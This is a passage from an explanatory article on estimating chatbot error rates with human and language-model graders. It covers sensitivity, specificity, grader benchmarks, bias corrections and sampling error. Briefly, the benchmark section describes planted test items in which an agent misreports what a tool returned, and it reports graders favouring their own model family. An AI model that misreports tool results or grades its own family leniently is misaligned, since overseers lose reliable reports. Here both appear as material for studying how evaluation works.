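Kappa also depends on how common errors are. Suppose two graders each catch 80% of errors, wrongly reject 2% of correct answers and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are wrong, their raw agreement is 82% and their kappa is 0.63. If 1% are wrong, raw agreement rises to 96% while kappa falls to 0.22, although the graders are as good as before. Publishing all four counts avoids this problem because readers can then calculate any measure they want.

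When experts disagree, the evaluator should find out why before settling on a verdict. One of them may have overlooked a word or used an old document, and will correct the grade when shown the evidence. If the grading rules are unclear, the evaluator should rewrite them and regrade every answer they affect. When the company's documents conflict or a rule has two reasonable readings, a third expert can decide, or the evaluator can report a range. For example, if both experts mark 12 of 200 answers wrong and can't agree on another eight, the error rate is between 6% and 10%. Forcing a majority verdict would hide that uncertainty, and the company would not learn that its rules are unclear.

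### Sensitivity and specificity

Most evaluators can't afford to have experts check thousands of answers, so they use a language model and compare some of its verdicts with human ones. They often publish only the raw agreement rate, such as the 75% that OpenAI reported for its claim checker. When errors are rare, a useless grader can score higher on this measure than a good one.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are wrong. One grader passes everything. Another catches 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly rejects 95 of the 1,900 correct answers:

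| | Passes everything | Catches most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the correct verdicts | 95% | 94.3% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95% |

The last two rows separate a grader's two kinds of mistake:

sensitivity = wrong answers that the grader marks wrong ÷ all wrong answers

specificity = correct answers that the grader passes ÷ all correct answers

Even the better grader is right about only 80 (46%) of the 175 answers it marks wrong. Withdrawing all 175 would remove more true answers than false ones.

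### How well language models find errors

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 language models as graders by planting errors for them to find. They took English and Chinese passages from Wikipedia and collections of factual questions, and had other models change names, numbers or details. They also altered one step in records of agents at work, for example by making an agent misreport what a tool had returned. Half of these test items contained an error.

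Graders could answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. A score of 50% is therefore what a model would get by guessing, or by being uncertain every time. These are some of the English results, with the fourth column worked out from the two before it:

| Grader | Passages: score | Passages: uncertain | Passages: right when it gave a verdict | Agent records: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 72.3% |
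| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 0.3% | 54% | 66.6% |

GPT-5 Mini scored low, but the verdicts it did give were more reliable than GPT-5.4's. A company could use such a grader for the clear cases and send the rest to a person. On agent records in Chinese, the best score was 64.6% and most models scored close to 50%.

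Graders were better at detecting that a passage contained an error than at locating the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% and GPT-5.4 scored 43% at finding the exact wrong words in English passages, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. A grader may therefore be accurate enough to estimate the share of responses that contain an error, but not the share of claims that are wrong.

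Another part of the test shows why sensitivity is meaningless on its own. It consists entirely of descriptions of invented things, so a grader that rejected everything would get full marks. Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% on the English descriptions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 53.4%. But Qwen3-8B did little better than chance on the mixed passages, so its high score probably just comes from rejecting a lot. Gemini answered "uncertain" 93% of the time and rejected the rest, so it never passed an invention as true.

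Planted errors may differ from those that chatbots make naturally. Qiu and colleagues checked this by running the same 14 graders on natural errors. For English passages, scores on the two kinds of error correlated at 0.95, so the benchmark is a good guide to which grader is better. For agent records, the accuracy scores correlated at only 0.17, so that score is a poor basis for choosing a grader for agents. Even a high correlation doesn't mean that a grader catches the same share of natural errors as of planted ones. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

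In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models as graders of whole conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, which may be a machine-learning paper, medical research or a company's annual report. One conversation has a single planted flaw, such as an invented answer, a contradiction of an earlier answer or a failure to ask what an ambiguous question means. The grader gets credit only if it correctly picks the better conversation, identifies the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

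Tang and colleagues rate graders and pairs on one scale, as in chess. If a grader has rating *g* and a pair has difficulty *d*, then

probability of full credit = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*d* − *g*) ÷ 400))

Their published ratings imply the following results on pairs of median difficulty:

| Grader | Rating | Invented answer (difficulty 849) | No request for clarification (difficulty 1525) |
|---|---|---|---|
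| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 99.7% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

Invented answers were among the easiest flaws to find because a grader can check them against the document. This is encouraging for companies that give the grader their current rules. But the figures don't apply directly to errors such as a wrong refund deadline, because Tang and colleagues left out plain factual errors as a category. Choosing between two conversations is also a different task from judging one. When the models scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated sound conversations over four points higher than flawed ones on average, while the three weakest graders rated them less than one point higher.

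The labels in such tests need checking too. Tang and colleagues read 120 of their own pairs and found 17 that were ambiguous or mislabelled. These were concentrated among the pairs that graders found hardest, so the published benchmark leaves out the hardest 5%.

### Favouritism, length and shared errors

A grader's sensitivity and specificity can differ from one chatbot to another. If they do, the grader can make one chatbot look better than another that is equally accurate.

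The best-known cause is that graders score their own model family too generously, as in the first version of FACTS Grounding. This distorts comparisons between bots. Suppose two bots are both wrong in 10% of answers, and the grader passes 95% of correct answers from either. If one bot is unrelated to the grader and the other is from its family, and the grader catches 80% of the first bot's errors but 60% of the second's, it will report error rates of 12.5% and 10.5% respectively.

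RankJudge reports a related effect. GPT-5.5 wrote the original conversations and came second as a grader. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, with only 107 usable pairs, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 hardly changed. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so favouring its own style wouldn't help it choose between them. It may instead be better at recognising flaws that it planted. Either way, evaluators should avoid using the same model to write and grade a test.

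Even an unbiased grader can be less accurate on long answers. Suppose a grader checks each claim separately and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. If one rejected claim makes the whole answer fail and the mistakes are independent, a completely accurate answer fails about 10% of the time with five claims and 33% with twenty. Real errors can also be harder to find in long texts, and Qiu and colleagues give length as one reason for the poor results on agent records. The evaluator can measure sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers. RankJudge's instructions for writing the conversations required the flawed turn to match the others in length and tone, so that its length wouldn't reveal it.

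The most dangerous mistakes are those that the grader and the chatbot share. If both learned from old web pages that tickets are refundable for 90 days, the grader will pass that false claim every time. Adding a second grader model won't help if it learned from the same pages. Planted errors are a poor test for this weakness because the grader may not share them. In Qiu and colleagues' study, models that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese were also better at locating errors in Chinese passages. This suggests that both tasks draw on the same knowledge, so a gap in that knowledge can both cause an error and prevent the grader from catching it. A grader that is given the current rules relies less on what it learned in training, but people still need to check some of the answers it passes.

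### Correcting the observed rate

If an evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, simple algebra can remove the average effect of its mistakes. Let *p* be the true error rate and *q* the rate that the grader reports. The grader marks two groups of answers wrong: the real errors it catches and the correct answers it wrongly rejects. So

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)

Multiplying out gives *q* = *p*(*s* + *c* − 1) + 1 − *c*, and solving for *p* gives

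*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and reports an error rate of 12% for the old rail bot and 6% for the new one. The true rates are

old bot: (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 = 9.3%

new bot: (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.01 ÷ 0.75 = 1.3%

The new bot makes a seventh as many errors as the old one, although the reported rates suggested half as many. Most of its reported 6% error rate comes from correct answers that the grader rejected. A grader with this specificity would reject 5% of the answers even from a bot that made no errors.

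The formula fails if *s* + *c* = 1, because such a grader rejects correct and wrong answers equally often and its verdicts contain no information. When half the test items are wrong, as in Qiu and colleagues' main tests, a grader that never answers "uncertain" gets a score equal to the average of *s* and *c*. A score near 50%, which most models got on the Chinese agent records, therefore means that *s* + *c* is close to 1 and the formula cannot give a useful estimate. The formula can also give a negative rate, either by chance or because the specificity is higher than the evaluator thought.

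The two inputs are themselves estimates, and small changes in specificity matter a great deal when errors are rare:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the grader reports 12% | True rate if it reports 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 8.1% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.2% | 1.2% |

Changing the sensitivity raises or lowers both rates by the same factor, so the old bot still makes seven times as many errors. Changing the specificity from 0.95 to 0.97 reduces the ratio to three.

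To put a margin of error on the corrected rate, the evaluator combines the uncertainty of all three estimates:

standard error of *p* ≈ √(*V*_q + *p*²*V*_s + (1 − *p*)²*V*_c) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Each *V* is the variance of one estimate, which for a share *x* of *n* answers is *x*(1 − *x*) ÷ *n*. Suppose the grader marked 1,000 answers from each bot, and the company estimated the grader's sensitivity from 50 wrong answers and its specificity from 200 correct ones. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time. The interval is 4.6% to 14.1% for the old bot and zero to 5.8% for the new one.

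The evidence that the new bot is better is stronger than these overlapping ranges suggest, because an error in the specificity moves both rates in the same direction. The difference between the bots is 0.06 ÷ 0.75 = 8 percentage points, with an interval of about 4.5 to 11.5. The company can be confident that the improvement is substantial, but not that it is sevenfold. This conclusion assumes that the grader is equally good at judging both bots.

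### Combining human and automatic grades

It is often simpler to have people grade a random sample of the bot's own answers and use them to correct the automatic rate directly. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and published it under that name in 2023. The estimate is

true rate ≈ *H* + *w* × (*A* − *a*)

*H* is the error rate people find in the sample, *a* is the rate the automatic grader gives for the same sample, and *A* is the rate it gives for all the answers. In the basic version, the weight *w* is 1.

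Suppose the language model grades 10,000 rail answers, one from each conversation, and marks 12% wrong. Fare specialists grade a random 400 of them and find 40 errors, or 10%. The model marked 52 of the same 400 wrong, or 13%. These were 32 of the 40 real errors and 20 correct answers. The model marked a higher share wrong in the sample than overall, by one percentage point, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average. The estimated true error rate is therefore 10% + (12% − 13%) = 9%.

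This method doesn't require the grader to be accurate, or to make the same mistakes for every bot. It does require correct human grades and a random sample. The quality of the automatic grader affects only how much precision it adds:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Human grades needed for equal precision without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human grades only | 10.0% | ± 2.9 points | 400 |
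| With the model, *w* = 1 | 9.0% | ± 2.7 points | about 490 |
| With the model, *w* = 0.57 | 9.4% | ± 2.2 points | about 690 |

In the basic version, the 10,000 automatic grades add only as much precision as about 90 extra human grades. Giving the automatic grades less weight works better here because they are noisy, and the evaluator can calculate the best weight from the 400 answers that have both grades. A much better grader, one that missed only two of the 40 errors and wrongly rejected four correct answers, would have made the basic version about as precise as 1,900 human grades.

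### Sampling error

Even a perfect grader leaves uncertainty, because it sees only some of a bot's answers. Suppose experts check 200 random answers and find no errors. A true error rate of zero would explain this, but so would a low rate and some luck. If the rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%

If graders find no errors in 200 answers, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or 15 wrong answers per thousand. When no errors are found, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of answers checked, so it takes about 3,000 answers without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If the graders catch only 80% of errors, the limit for 200 answers rises to 1.9%.

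The range is also wide when the sample contains errors. Twelve errors in 200 answers give an error rate of 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10.2%. An evaluator would need about 1,900 answers from each version of the bot to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 6% to 4%.

These calculations treat every graded item as separate evidence, which is rarely true of claims. If a bot retrieves the wrong page, several claims in the same answer will probably be wrong. For *m* claims per answer, with a correlation *r* between the correctness of claims in the same answer, the effective number of claims is

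effective number = number of claims ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If 1,000 claims are drawn five per answer, with a correlation of 0.3 between claims in the same answer, they are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ 2.2, or about 455, independent claims. If 10% of the claims are wrong, the margin of error is ± 2.8 percentage points, compared with ± 1.9 for 1,000 independent claims. Checking two claims from each of 500 answers would take the same amount of grading but be equivalent to about 770 independent claims, so it is usually better to sample more answers than to check every claim in a few.

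The same problem arises at higher levels, because answers in the same conversation are related, as are answers to the same question. The broadcasters graded 2,709 answers to only 30 questions, or about 90 per question. The share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about the World Cup to 48% for one about Trump's trade war. If the correlation between answers to the same question were only 0.05, the 2,709 answers would give an estimate for news questions in general about as precise as one from 500 independent answers. A similar effect occurs in RankJudge, where one ambiguous pair can mislead many graders at once, so Tang and colleagues treat all the verdicts on a pair as a single cluster.

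### What a published rate must state

A reader can use a published error rate only if it comes with the following information. The examples again use the 10,000 rail answers.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Result and margin of error | 9.4% of answers contain a false claim (95% interval: 7.2% to 11.7%) |
| System | version 3 of the rail bot, with document search and default settings |
| Questions | random sample of all customer questions in November 2026, one answer per conversation |
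| Definition of an error | any claim that was false on the day of the answer, however minor; omissions reported separately |
| Unit and denominator | answers with at least one error ÷ all answers, including those in which the bot declined |
| Standard of truth | the company's conditions and fares in force that day; the conditions take precedence over help pages |
| Human graders | two fare specialists per answer; both marked 34 answers wrong, one of them marked 12 and neither marked 354; a third specialist settled the 12 |
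| Automatic grader | name and version of a model from a different family than the bot's, with access to the current rules |
| Grader's accuracy on this bot's answers | sensitivity 32 of 40; specificity 340 of 360 |
| Numbers graded | 10,000 answers by the model, 400 of them also by people |
| Calculation | prediction-powered inference with a weight of 0.57; uncorrected automatic rate 12% |
| Clustering | none within conversations, because the sample has one answer from each |
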